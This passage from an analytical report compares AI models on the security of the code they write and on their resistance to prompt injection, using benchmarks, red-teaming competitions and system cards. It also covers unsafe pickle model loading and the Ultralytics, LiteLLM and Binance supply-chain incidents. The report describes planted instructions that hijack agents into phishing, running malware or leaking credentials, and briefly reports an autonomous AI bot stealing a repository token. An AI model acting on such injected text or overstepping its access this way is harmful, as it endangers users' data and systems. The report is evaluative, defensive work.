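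The researchers argue that this was a failure to apply the principles fully, because the package service could make requests that nobody checked. That is a fair reading, but an ordinary software team may find the principles even harder to apply, because it has fewer security engineers than OpenAI and probably more shared services that it has forgotten about. OpenAI had also switched off some of the models' own safeguards for these tests, so the incident can't show whether the agents would have behaved the same way with them on. A cautious team would want protection in both the system and the model.

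Some useful tasks require an assistant to act on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. Current designs usually ask the user to confirm, but this stops working once the user starts clicking "yes" without reading. A team can restrict such an assistant to the calendar, but still depends on the model to tell real meeting requests from malicious ones, so it has a reason to compare models on that ability.

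## Whether models differ enough in security for the choice to matter

Comparing models on security is worth the effort only if they differ enough to affect a project and the difference lasts long enough for a team to use it. In the earlier example, if security has a modest weight, a wide security gap between models P and Q could change the choice, but a narrow one rarely would. A team can look up a file format or a provider's data terms, but it has to run tests, or trust somebody else's, to compare the code that models write or their resistance to manipulation. Researchers have now run such tests on dozens of models.

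### Flaws in the code that models write

In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether naming an industry in a prompt changes the security of the code a model writes. They wrote nine Python tasks that each invite one common weakness, such as SQL injection in a function that searches a database. They adapted each task to eight fields of critical infrastructure, from hospitals to nuclear plants, with two versions for each field. One version changed only the vocabulary, and the other also described the system and its users. Seven models answered every prompt five times, for 5,355 evaluations in total, and two scanning programs searched the code for insecure patterns.

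The industry wording had no reliable effect. The scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from plain prompts, 13.2% with new vocabulary and 11.4% with a full industry description, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size (*p* = 0.24). Control prompts about online shops and online courses gave 10.5%. A more detailed analysis found fewer flags with industry descriptions on two of the nine tasks, but the researchers had also changed what those tasks asked for, so the wording may not be the cause.

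Differences between models were a little clearer. Five models wrote code for every prompt, and their flagged share ranged from 11.6% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 16.1% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek R1's share was only 1.8%, but it wrote code for just 43% of the prompts, and some of that code was malformed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS returned nothing.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's data give only modest support to their conclusion that choosing a model is a more reliable way to improve security than rewording prompts. Of the 515 flags, 410 came from a single task, which asked for a function that loads saved settings. The models nearly always used Python's unsafe pickle format. That task made up one ninth of the prompts, so a model that failed it every time and failed nothing else would score 11.1%. Three of the five models are within one percentage point of that figure. Most of the ranking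 therefore depends on the other 105 flags, which came from two tasks.

The models' ranking also changes with the prompts. The researchers say that differences between models persist in every condition, and describe Gemma 3 as high in all of them. But the percentages in their appendix work out to 38 flagged programs out of 360 for Gemma 3 under full industry descriptions, the same number as for Llama 4 Maverick and the lowest of the five models. When only the vocabulary was changed, the scanners flagged 76 of Gemma 3's 360 programs. A team that wrote detailed prompts would have had no security reason to avoid Gemma 3, although it is at the bottom of the table.

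The flags are also an imperfect measure. A flag marks a suspicious pattern and does not prove that an attacker could exploit it, although 92% of the 50 flags that the researchers checked by hand were genuine. Missed faults are the bigger problem. Six of the nine tasks produced no flags for any model, but the two researchers read 90 programs from those tasks and found 24 (26.7%) vulnerable. One of the six tasks invited cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other people's browsers, and 14 of the 15 programs they read from it were vulnerable. Including those faults would raise all the rates and could change the order of the models.

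Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found much higher rates in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, which used different tasks and tools. They gave 81 Python tasks to seven coding assistants, most of them built on models from around 2024, and counted 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 resulting programs. At least one vulnerability appeared in 73% of the programs from Amazon's CodeWhisperer and in 85–90% of those from the other six. IBM's watsonx had the second-fewest vulnerabilities in total, but the largest number of critical ones and the highest rate per line of code, so a buyer's ranking of it would depend on the measure.

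Much of CodeWhisperer's lead comes from one setting. About 263 of the vulnerabilities came from code that left a web application in debug mode, which can expose data and let a stranger run commands. CodeWhisperer's code never did this. Without those cases, the other six tools would average about 106 vulnerabilities each, close to CodeWhisperer's 98. A team that always turns debug mode off before release would gain little from choosing CodeWhisperer.

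*Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerable code in 48.4% to 62.4% of their outputs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest and GPT-4o the highest. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 58.4% in that test and 15.0% in SECDRIFT. The tests use different tasks and different ways of finding flaws, so rates from different tests cannot be compared.

### Whether more capable models write safer code

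Newer models write safer code, though progress is uneven. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven families of models over three generations each. They had 32 models attempt each of 119 short programming tasks 100 times, without mentioning security in the prompts. For each of the 380,800 programs, one test checked whether it worked and another fed it an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. A program that fails the second test has behaved insecurely, which is stronger evidence than a warning from a code scanner.

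The researchers measured the share of programs that worked but were insecure, which are the programs most likely to get past a developer who checks only that the code runs. Among the newest flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 13%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 28%. OpenAI's share was down from 30% with GPT-4o, while Google's had barely changed from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini had still become much more capable between those two versions. The share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%.

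A team that accepted 1,000 such programs would get about 130 insecure ones from GPT-5.6 Sol and 280 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark uses tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, so the numbers would be lower in everyday work. Even so, a twofold difference is large enough to affect the choice of a coding model.

How much a team gains from choosing a more secure model depends on what it builds. In these tests, OpenAI's newest flagship wrote no code vulnerable to cross-site scripting, while nearly all of Qwen's working programs for the same tasks were vulnerable. Almost every model failed to clean text before writing it to a log, so choosing another model would not help there. For 27 of the 32 models, C was the language with the highest rate of insecure programs. Some of these comparisons use only one or two tasks per weakness, and the tasks may have been in the newer models' training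 data, which would exaggerate their improvement.

An upgrade can also reduce security. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's compact model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. Compact models produced significantly more working but insecure code than their flagships in eight of 22 comparisons. They produced significantly less in only one, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other 13 showed no significant difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with a higher version number or a higher price is more secure.

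Buyers also can't predict whether a model family has become more secure from whether it is open-weight. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, on the same benchmark, found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Meta's open-weight Llama models had not. But Santos de Moura and colleagues found improvement in all five of the other open-weight families they tested. The two studies agree closely on OpenAI's models, for which the earlier study found that working but insecure code fell from 36% to 14%.

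*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on writing scripts for Ansible, a tool that sets up servers. A mistake in such a script goes straight into a running system. The researchers asked each model for a script to install a web server and gave no guidance on security. All 16 scripts had insecure features, and none used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords. On a security scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and 15 of them scored below the average for a collection of mostly human-written scripts.

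The researchers then added detailed requirements, including 21 controls from a published security standard for the web server and seven for a database. Only four of the 16 models produced valid scripts that the researchers judged to meet them. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coding benchmark score, but its code was incomplete and contained syntax errors. Pixtral Large, a Mistral model with no published coding score, was one of the four.

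The models counted as "meeting the requirements" varied widely. Claude Opus 4's scripts passed 95% of the web server controls and all of the database controls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's passed 38% and 86%. Each model wrote only one script per system in each test, so a second run might have produced a different group of four. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow long lists of requirements better. Still, models that performed similarly without guidance differed sharply once the prompt asked for security. Choosing a model carefully may therefore help a team more if it writes security requirements into its prompts.

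### How often attackers succeed

Models differ far more in resistance to manipulation. In early experiments, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used the AgentDojo benchmark to test whether planted text could hijack an agent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

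The announcement is political in tone and includes a statement by the Commerce Secretary about "adversary AI". It also gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, which could mean 12% versus 1% or 60% versus 5%. The four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result does not show that American models in general are more resistant.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held soon afterwards, in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 models with hidden instructions. The models worked through simulated jobs such as sorting email, reviewing code and approving bookings. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The security firm Gray Swan ran the contest, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security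 Institute and several AI companies, and hid the models' names from the participants.

In a red-teaming competition, 8,648 of about 272,000 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario each model faced, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the models "differed sharply" and suggests that such comparisons can help people judge models they might adopt.

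Participants knew more than most real attackers, because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the model had to take. But they had only one planted message per attempt and could not follow it up. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on, and some models received more attempts than others. The percentages therefore don't show how often real attacks would succeed. An earlier Gray Swan contest with different rules had a similar overall result, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about one in 29 (Gray Swan, 2025).

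Capability was a poor guide to resistance here too. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science (a correlation of −0.31, not statistically significant with 13 models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini. Within the Claude family, larger models did resist better. The researchers think the maker's training methods matter more than general ability. If so, a less capable model is not necessarily less secure. In a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the leading Chinese models about eight months behind American ones in capability, but that lag alone doesn't show how well they resist manipulation.

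The range is wider still when a test includes small and old models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on preparing compliance paperwork from documents that contained planted instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 89.7% against a small Qwen model. Success rates also varied widely by type of attack. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked data in 2% of attempts and never abandoned its instructions. GPT-4o leaked data in 40% of attempts and falsified content every time an attack tried to make it do so. For a team that produces safety certificates, the falsification rate matters more than the average.

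### What the makers report

Some makers publish attack results in a system card, a document that describes how they tested a model before release. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* those for two later Claude models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family:

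| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
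| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's hidden-instruction tests | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's hidden-instruction tests | 1 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's hidden-instruction tests | 1 | 2.94% |

The Opus 4.6 rows range from 0% to 78.6%, so a team choosing an agent that writes code in a restricted environment should reach a different conclusion about the model than a team choosing one that clicks through web pages. The figures for GPT-5.6 also depend on where the attack comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time when the user typed the malicious instruction. The much higher rates in the table are for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files.

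Luna resisted hidden instructions slightly better than Sol, but Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Luna wrote less secure code. A single security score for each model would hide that trade-off. Anthropic's results also vary by test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier Claude models.

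New models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have mostly been more secure than their old ones. Opus 5's browser agent withstood every attack in 129 scenarios. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside tests show Google's progress. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the competition's models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

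Models that look about equally secure in short conversations can differ in longer ones. Cisco, which sells security products, tested how often attackers could get leading models to produce forbidden content such as hate speech. With a single message, attacks succeeded 2.74% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2.19% against a rival. Over several messages, the rates rose to 24.68% and 11.16%.

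### What happens over fifty attempts

Suppose an attacker can send an assistant 50 emails, and each has an independent 1% chance of manipulating the model. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of 39.5%. If each email has a 10% chance, the probability is 99.5%. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
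|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |

A more resistant model helps most when an attacker gets few tries. Over 10 attempts, lowering the attacker's success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% cuts the chance of at least one success from about two in three to one in ten. Over 200 attempts, the attacker will probably succeed at either rate. A team that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages therefore benefits more from a resistant model than a team that lets attackers keep trying. Even a 0.1% rate leaves a real risk for an assistant that reads thousands of messages from strangers, so a low rate does not make a system safe without limits on what the model can do.

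Real attempts are not independent, however. The success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% over 200, whereas independent attempts would have made success nearly certain. In the competition, about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 produced no successes in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so a team would learn more from the results for a scenario like its own than from the average.

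### Whether a ranking lasts

Claude Opus 4.5 has ranked first for resistance to manipulation fairly consistently across tests. It came first in the competition, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that it also beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on another Gray Swan test, in which attacks on rivals succeeded up to 92% of the time. It came first again when the researchers reran the competition's successful attacks, with 2.5% working against it. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. This one-way pattern suggests a real difference in resistance, since it would be unlikely if attackers had only tried harder against some models.

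The order is less reliable lower in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, largely because attacks on its computer-use agent succeeded 16.2% of the time. But in the second test, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse than Gemini. A team that needs an agent to handle documents but not operate a screen could be wrong to rule out Gemini 2.5 Pro because of its overall attack success rate.

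Much of this evidence also comes from one firm. Gray Swan ran the competition and built the test that Anthropic cites, and it works with the companies whose models it ranks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* also ranks a Claude model first, but it compares that model with an OpenAI model from 2024 and three small open-weight models. A comparison of current models by a tester with no ties to their makers would be better evidence.

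For code, no comparable leader stands out across tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads the newest flagships that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, but they did not include Claude models, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o came last in *Broken by Default*. The difference between those two results is good evidence that OpenAI's models have improved, and a team relying on results for GPT-4o would badly misjudge GPT-5.6 Sol.

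Security rankings go out of date quickly because makers replace their models. By the time Dziemian and colleagues published their results in March 2026, Anthropic had released a successor to the winner, and Google had replaced the model in last place. Attackers improve as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that a more capable model used as an attacker was better at sharing successful strategies and at wording its messages to avoid suspicion. A model's score can therefore come to overstate its security even if the model never changes.

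Frequent testing partly solves this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan now holds its competition repeatedly, with rounds in late 2025 and several more up to August 2026. Many of the teams Yaron surveyed update their models every month, so even a quarterly ranking would miss some of their decisions. These teams would need to rerun a small set of their own security tests with each update.

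The evidence is good enough to rule out a model that attackers manipulate many times as often as its rivals on a similar task. But attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77% of the time against Sol, and that difference is too small to justify choosing Luna. It could easily reverse with a new set of attacks, and Sol's better code may matter more to the project.

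## What functionality-first adoption does to security

If teams choose models for functionality and seldom check their security, models with publicly known weaknesses should turn up in working software. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. Hugging Face has built Protect AI's scans into its own site, so developers could have found the warnings easily. The researchers found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories, the folders where projects keep their code.

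The database covers files that can run hostile code when a program loads them, models that contain a backdoor, and models with operations that can do harm while the model is running. Among the 289 models whose use the researchers later examined in detail, unsafe loading was the main problem, affecting 237.

### How loading a file can run code

To use a stored model, a program must first turn its file back into numbers and structures in memory, a step called deserialization. A pickle file stores these as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, which is why *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls such a file a "pickle program". Most of the instructions are harmless, such as those that create a table and fill it with numbers. But some make Python call whatever function the file's writer has named. An attacker can name one that passes commands to the operating system and give it a command that downloads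 and starts another program.

A developer who loads this file sees nothing unusual. Python works through the list and carries out the attacker's instruction with the developer's permissions, so the new program can read any password or cloud key that the developer can. Python then finishes rebuilding the model, which may work perfectly and perform as well as its maker promised when the team tests it on their own data.

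The safer SafeTensors format stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a loader has no instructions to carry out. A model gives the same answers in either format, so in principle a team can avoid this weakness without losing functionality, as long as someone has published a SafeTensors copy.

Pickle was long the usual format for shared models. *PickleFuzzer* cites one estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023, and another that monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Newer models seem to use it much less. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%).

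*DITTO* also reports how Hugging Face's scanners had labelled 8,859 of the files: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A developer who sees "caution" on a third of all pickle files will probably start ignoring it. "Unsafe" is rare enough to stand out, but Digregorio and colleagues' test exploits showed that the scanners can miss a real attack.

### From the hub into other people's products

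The sentiment classifier mentioned earlier shows how widely a flagged file can spread. Excluding models that exist only for testing software, it was the flagged model developers referred to most, with 594 mentions. The 24 models built from it had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 had moved to SafeTensors. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, though several had triggered warnings about their pickle files.

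The classifier also appears in 82 Spaces, which are web applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users. Some of these load the model directly, so the hosting server may open the pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues also report that five repositories publish container images that include the classifier. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and companies can copy it onto their servers.

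The danger is probably smaller than it sounds for one of the five projects, Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Its code that names the classifier is written in TypeScript, and pickle is a Python format, so the tool probably sends text to a copy of the model that Hugging Face runs and never opens the file itself. If so, the container image contains the classifier's name but not its pickle file, and a company that installs the image is not exposed to the flagged risk.

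The totals for all the flagged models are:

| Where they appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| As the base of other models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Derived models seldom seem to inherit their flags from their parent models. Of the flagged models, 3,765 name a parent, but only 57 of them have a parent that is also flagged in the database. Some parents may not have been scanned. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that people adapted an unflagged model and saved the result in an unsafe format.

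### What developers' code does with a flagged model

Nguyen and colleagues next studied 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They traced each flagged model's name through the program and used an algorithm to find the most common structures, which fell into four patterns. In the simplest, the program passes the name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In the second, it stores the name in a variable first. In the third, the name passes through a function written by the project's developers, which makes the loading harder to spot. In the fourth, the program downloads or loads the model only under some condition, such as having no saved copy.

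None of the recurring patterns included a provenance check, which confirms where a file came from or that nobody has altered it. A program could do this by computing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, and comparing it with the one the maker published. The conditions in the fourth pattern only handled practical choices, such as which of several models to load.

This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but not that nobody makes them. The algorithm kept at most the 50 most frequent structures for each software library, so it would miss a check that only a few projects make. The researchers had also removed most text from the programs before the search, so a developer who tied a project to one exact version of a model by writing that version's identifier into the code could look the same as one who had not.

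A provenance check would also not help with many of these models. It can detect that someone has replaced a file since its maker published it, but if the original file was unsafe, the hash will match and the program will load it.

The researchers then asked whether the code could trigger the weakness for which a model had been flagged. They took the three most common libraries that can load an unsafe pickle file and two that can run unsafe operations, and examined 554 load paths, the routes by which a program loads a flagged model. In 553 of them, the program used a function that could trigger the weakness and had no safeguard explicitly switched on:

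| What the code did | Load paths |
|---|---|
| Loaded a pickle model with a function that offers no safeguard | 272 |
| Loaded a pickle model with the available safeguard left out or turned off | 261 |
| Loaded a Keras model without setting safe mode | 16 |
| Loaded an unsafe TensorFlow file directly | 4 |

This does not mean that 99.8% of the 21,313 mentions are dangerous. The researchers chose libraries that can trigger these weaknesses and left out code that only downloads a file, which removed many harmless cases. They also treated a missing setting as if the developer had turned it off. Newer versions of PyTorch turn their safeguard on by default, so some of the 261 paths may be safe on an up-to-date computer.

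In 48 paths, developers had explicitly allowed the program to run code from the model's own repository, which it does not do by default. Some models will not load without their custom code, so a developer who has already picked one for its abilities has to grant the permission or look for another model. This is one way that choosing on functionality can lead directly to a less secure setting.

### What the counts cannot show

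A flag is only a warning, and most flagged files may never have harmed anyone. A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, since the 5,040 repositories may include abandoned experiments and student exercises. The most-mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, and projects use it mainly in automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present their numbers as an estimate of exposure and do not claim that anyone has exploited these models. The true exposure could also be larger, because their search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

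The 22.1% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If developers used 40% of similar unflagged models, the warnings would seem to deter many people, but if they used 22% of those models too, the warnings would seem to make no difference. The counts do not show whether developers added a model before or after the database flagged it. A team that chose the sentiment classifier before the flag appeared did not ignore a warning at the time, although it may have ignored one since.

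Nguyen and colleagues only conjecture about motives. They write that developers may put performance or ease of use ahead of security, or may know too little about the risks when they select a model, and they suggest surveying developers to find out. These explanations match two of the views already discussed, that teams gain little from security and that they lack the knowledge to judge it. The code would look the same under either explanation, or if developers had copied a loading example from a tutorial, which takes less thought than either explanation assumes.

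### Ultralytics, December 2024

Confirmed attacks show actual harm, so we can ask whether a different model would have prevented each one. Ultralytics is a Python library for running YOLO models, which find objects in images. It had been downloaded about 60 million times, according to the security company ReversingLabs. In December 2024, attackers inserted a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

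The attackers did this without changing the project's public source code. PyPI (2024), the site from which most Python programmers install packages, traced the first malicious releases to a cache of temporary files that the project's automated build system reused. According to ReversingLabs, the attackers got in through a known type of flaw in that system and probably stole a publishing token (a kind of password for releasing new versions), which they used for a second wave on December 7. PyPI lists four malicious versions. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were available for more than 12 hours.

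The attackers put their code in the package itself, so they did not need a malicious pickle file. The mining program started when a user's code created a YOLO model, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities. That timing makes the attack resemble unsafe model loading, and Nguyen and colleagues mention the attack when they warn about how YOLO opens pickle files.

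A team that compared several YOLO models and picked the one with the cleanest file would still have run the cryptocurrency miner, because the miner came with the package. A team that chose a model from another family, with another library, would have avoided it, but no security test of the models would have given the team a reason to make that choice. Teams that kept an older version of the package for those few days were also safe.

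### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives developers one interface for sending requests to many models. It had over 95 million downloads a month when attackers released two malicious versions on March 24, 2026, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). The malicious code collected login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files where developers often keep passwords. It also installed a backdoor that could fetch more hostile code. Datadog's *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) advises anyone who installed either version to assume that every credential on the machine has leaked.

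The attackers probably got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, and automatically took whatever version was newest. Integrity360, a security company, gives this sequence:

1. In late February, an autonomous AI bot exploited a badly configured process in Trivy's repository and stole a token with extensive permissions.
2. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to release a version of Trivy that steals credentials.
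3. LiteLLM's build system ran the new Trivy, which took the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish releases.

Paganini and the UAE Cyber Security Council also name Trivy as the likely route, though both stop short of certainty.

No choice of model could have helped here. LiteLLM lets teams switch easily between models, and the malicious versions stole the same credentials whichever model a team was calling. How teams choose models may still matter indirectly. Tools like LiteLLM are most useful to teams that add models often, and those teams tend to have more keys in their configuration files because each provider issues its own.

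### Binance, October 2026

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea has denied the accusation. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets and has said it is repaying affected customers.

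*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account of the attack that Binance published on November 3. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they approached a second engineer about a fake job. Near the end of an interview, they had the engineer download an "assignment" onto a work computer, containing malware that the computer's security software didn't detect.

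On October 20, the hackers used this second engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took over the computers of two employees who worked on the wallets. One of the two was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token for deploying new software. On October 29, working from the other employee's computer, the hackers used that token to install a malicious program. The first transfers began within about ten minutes after they finished, and 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left Binance's wallets in four minutes.

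The AI tool was therefore one step in a long chain. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the other steps were traditional hacking methods and that "None of it required a model". They included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. (Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it has a commercial interest in fake interviews.)

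Muncaster's summary does not name the model or explain how the hackers used the AI tool, so it is unclear whether a different model would have stopped them at that point. The hackers may have given the model instructions that a more resistant one would have refused. But they were working from an engineer's computer, so their requests would have seemed to come from that engineer. A request from an engineer to run a setup script on another machine is hardly suspicious, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to engineers. Or the hackers may have bypassed the model and used the tool's connections to the other computers directly, in which case the model's resistance to manipulation would have made no difference.

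Tighter permissions on the tool seem more likely to have stopped the hackers. If the tool had been unable to control the wallet engineers' computers, the hackers would have needed another way in. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, and Muncaster's list of repairs does not include a change of model. Even with the tool restricted, hackers who had already spent months on the attack might have found another route, since a single engineer's laptop held a token that could install new software on the wallet system.

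### Selection, settings and permissions

The best evidence that the choice of a model affects security comes from file formats. In 276 of the 553 unsafe load paths, the loading function had no safeguard or the file was in an unsafe format, so a developer would have needed a different file or a different way to load it. In the other 277, the developer could have switched on a safeguard without choosing another model, although the safeguard might have blocked the file. By this rough count, model selection and loading settings matter about equally. Even in the first group, the developer would rarely need a less capable model, because somebody can convert the original to SafeTensors on an isolated computer.

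That evidence concerns exposure, though, and none of the 553 load paths is known to have led to an attack. The three incidents did cause harm, but the attackers relied on a build system, an automatically updated scanner, stolen tokens and broad permissions. The Binance theft is the only one in which a different model might have hindered them.

Three incidents are too few to show how often model choice matters, and the public record probably makes it look less important than it is. Investigators look closely at a record-breaking theft or an attack on a package with millions of users. If a small company's email assistant forwards ten invoices to a stranger, the company may never notice, let alone report it. Models differ more in their resistance to this kind of attack than in any other security property that researchers have measured, so the incidents where model choice matters most may be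 the least likely to become public.

Putting functionality first could also do harm through decisions other than the choice of a model. An AI tool that can control colleagues' computers saves more work than one that cannot, and a scanner that updates itself spares someone from approving each version. Teams that want a model quickly may well accept such arrangements for the same reason. This is plausible for both LiteLLM and Binance, but the public accounts describe what the attackers exploited, not why the systems were set up that way. To see whether it has done the same, a company could check who approved its AI tools' permissions and whether that person knew what the tools could reach.

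## Measures inside projects and tools that could raise security's weight

In half of the unsafe load paths Nguyen and colleagues found, a developer could have switched on a safeguard and kept the same model. A library's maintainers can also switch it on for everybody. Doing so requires nothing of developers, so it works whether they neglect security because they know little about it or because they gain little from it. Ranking tools, documentation and company procedures only work if somebody decides to use them, and there is much less evidence for them.

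### Safer files and loading settings

Hugging Face released the SafeTensors format in September 2022. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files, and that repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* found thousands of pickle files in recently created, popular repositories, so pickle isn't confined to old models. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often keep the pickle copy as well, and a program that loads the pickle copy gets no protection from the new format.

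SafeTensors also doesn't protect against code that comes with a model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that a researcher who invents a new model design has to publish Python files describing how to use the weights, because standard libraries don't support the design. Their study covers about 45,000 repositories with such code on five hubs. Loading one of these models with the setting "trust_remote_code" switched on runs those files with the user's permissions, even if the weights are in a safe format.

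PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has a setting called "weights_only" that makes pickle files safer to load. It limits the loader to a short list of approved functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers. If the file refers to any other function, such as one that passes commands to the operating system, loading stops with an error.

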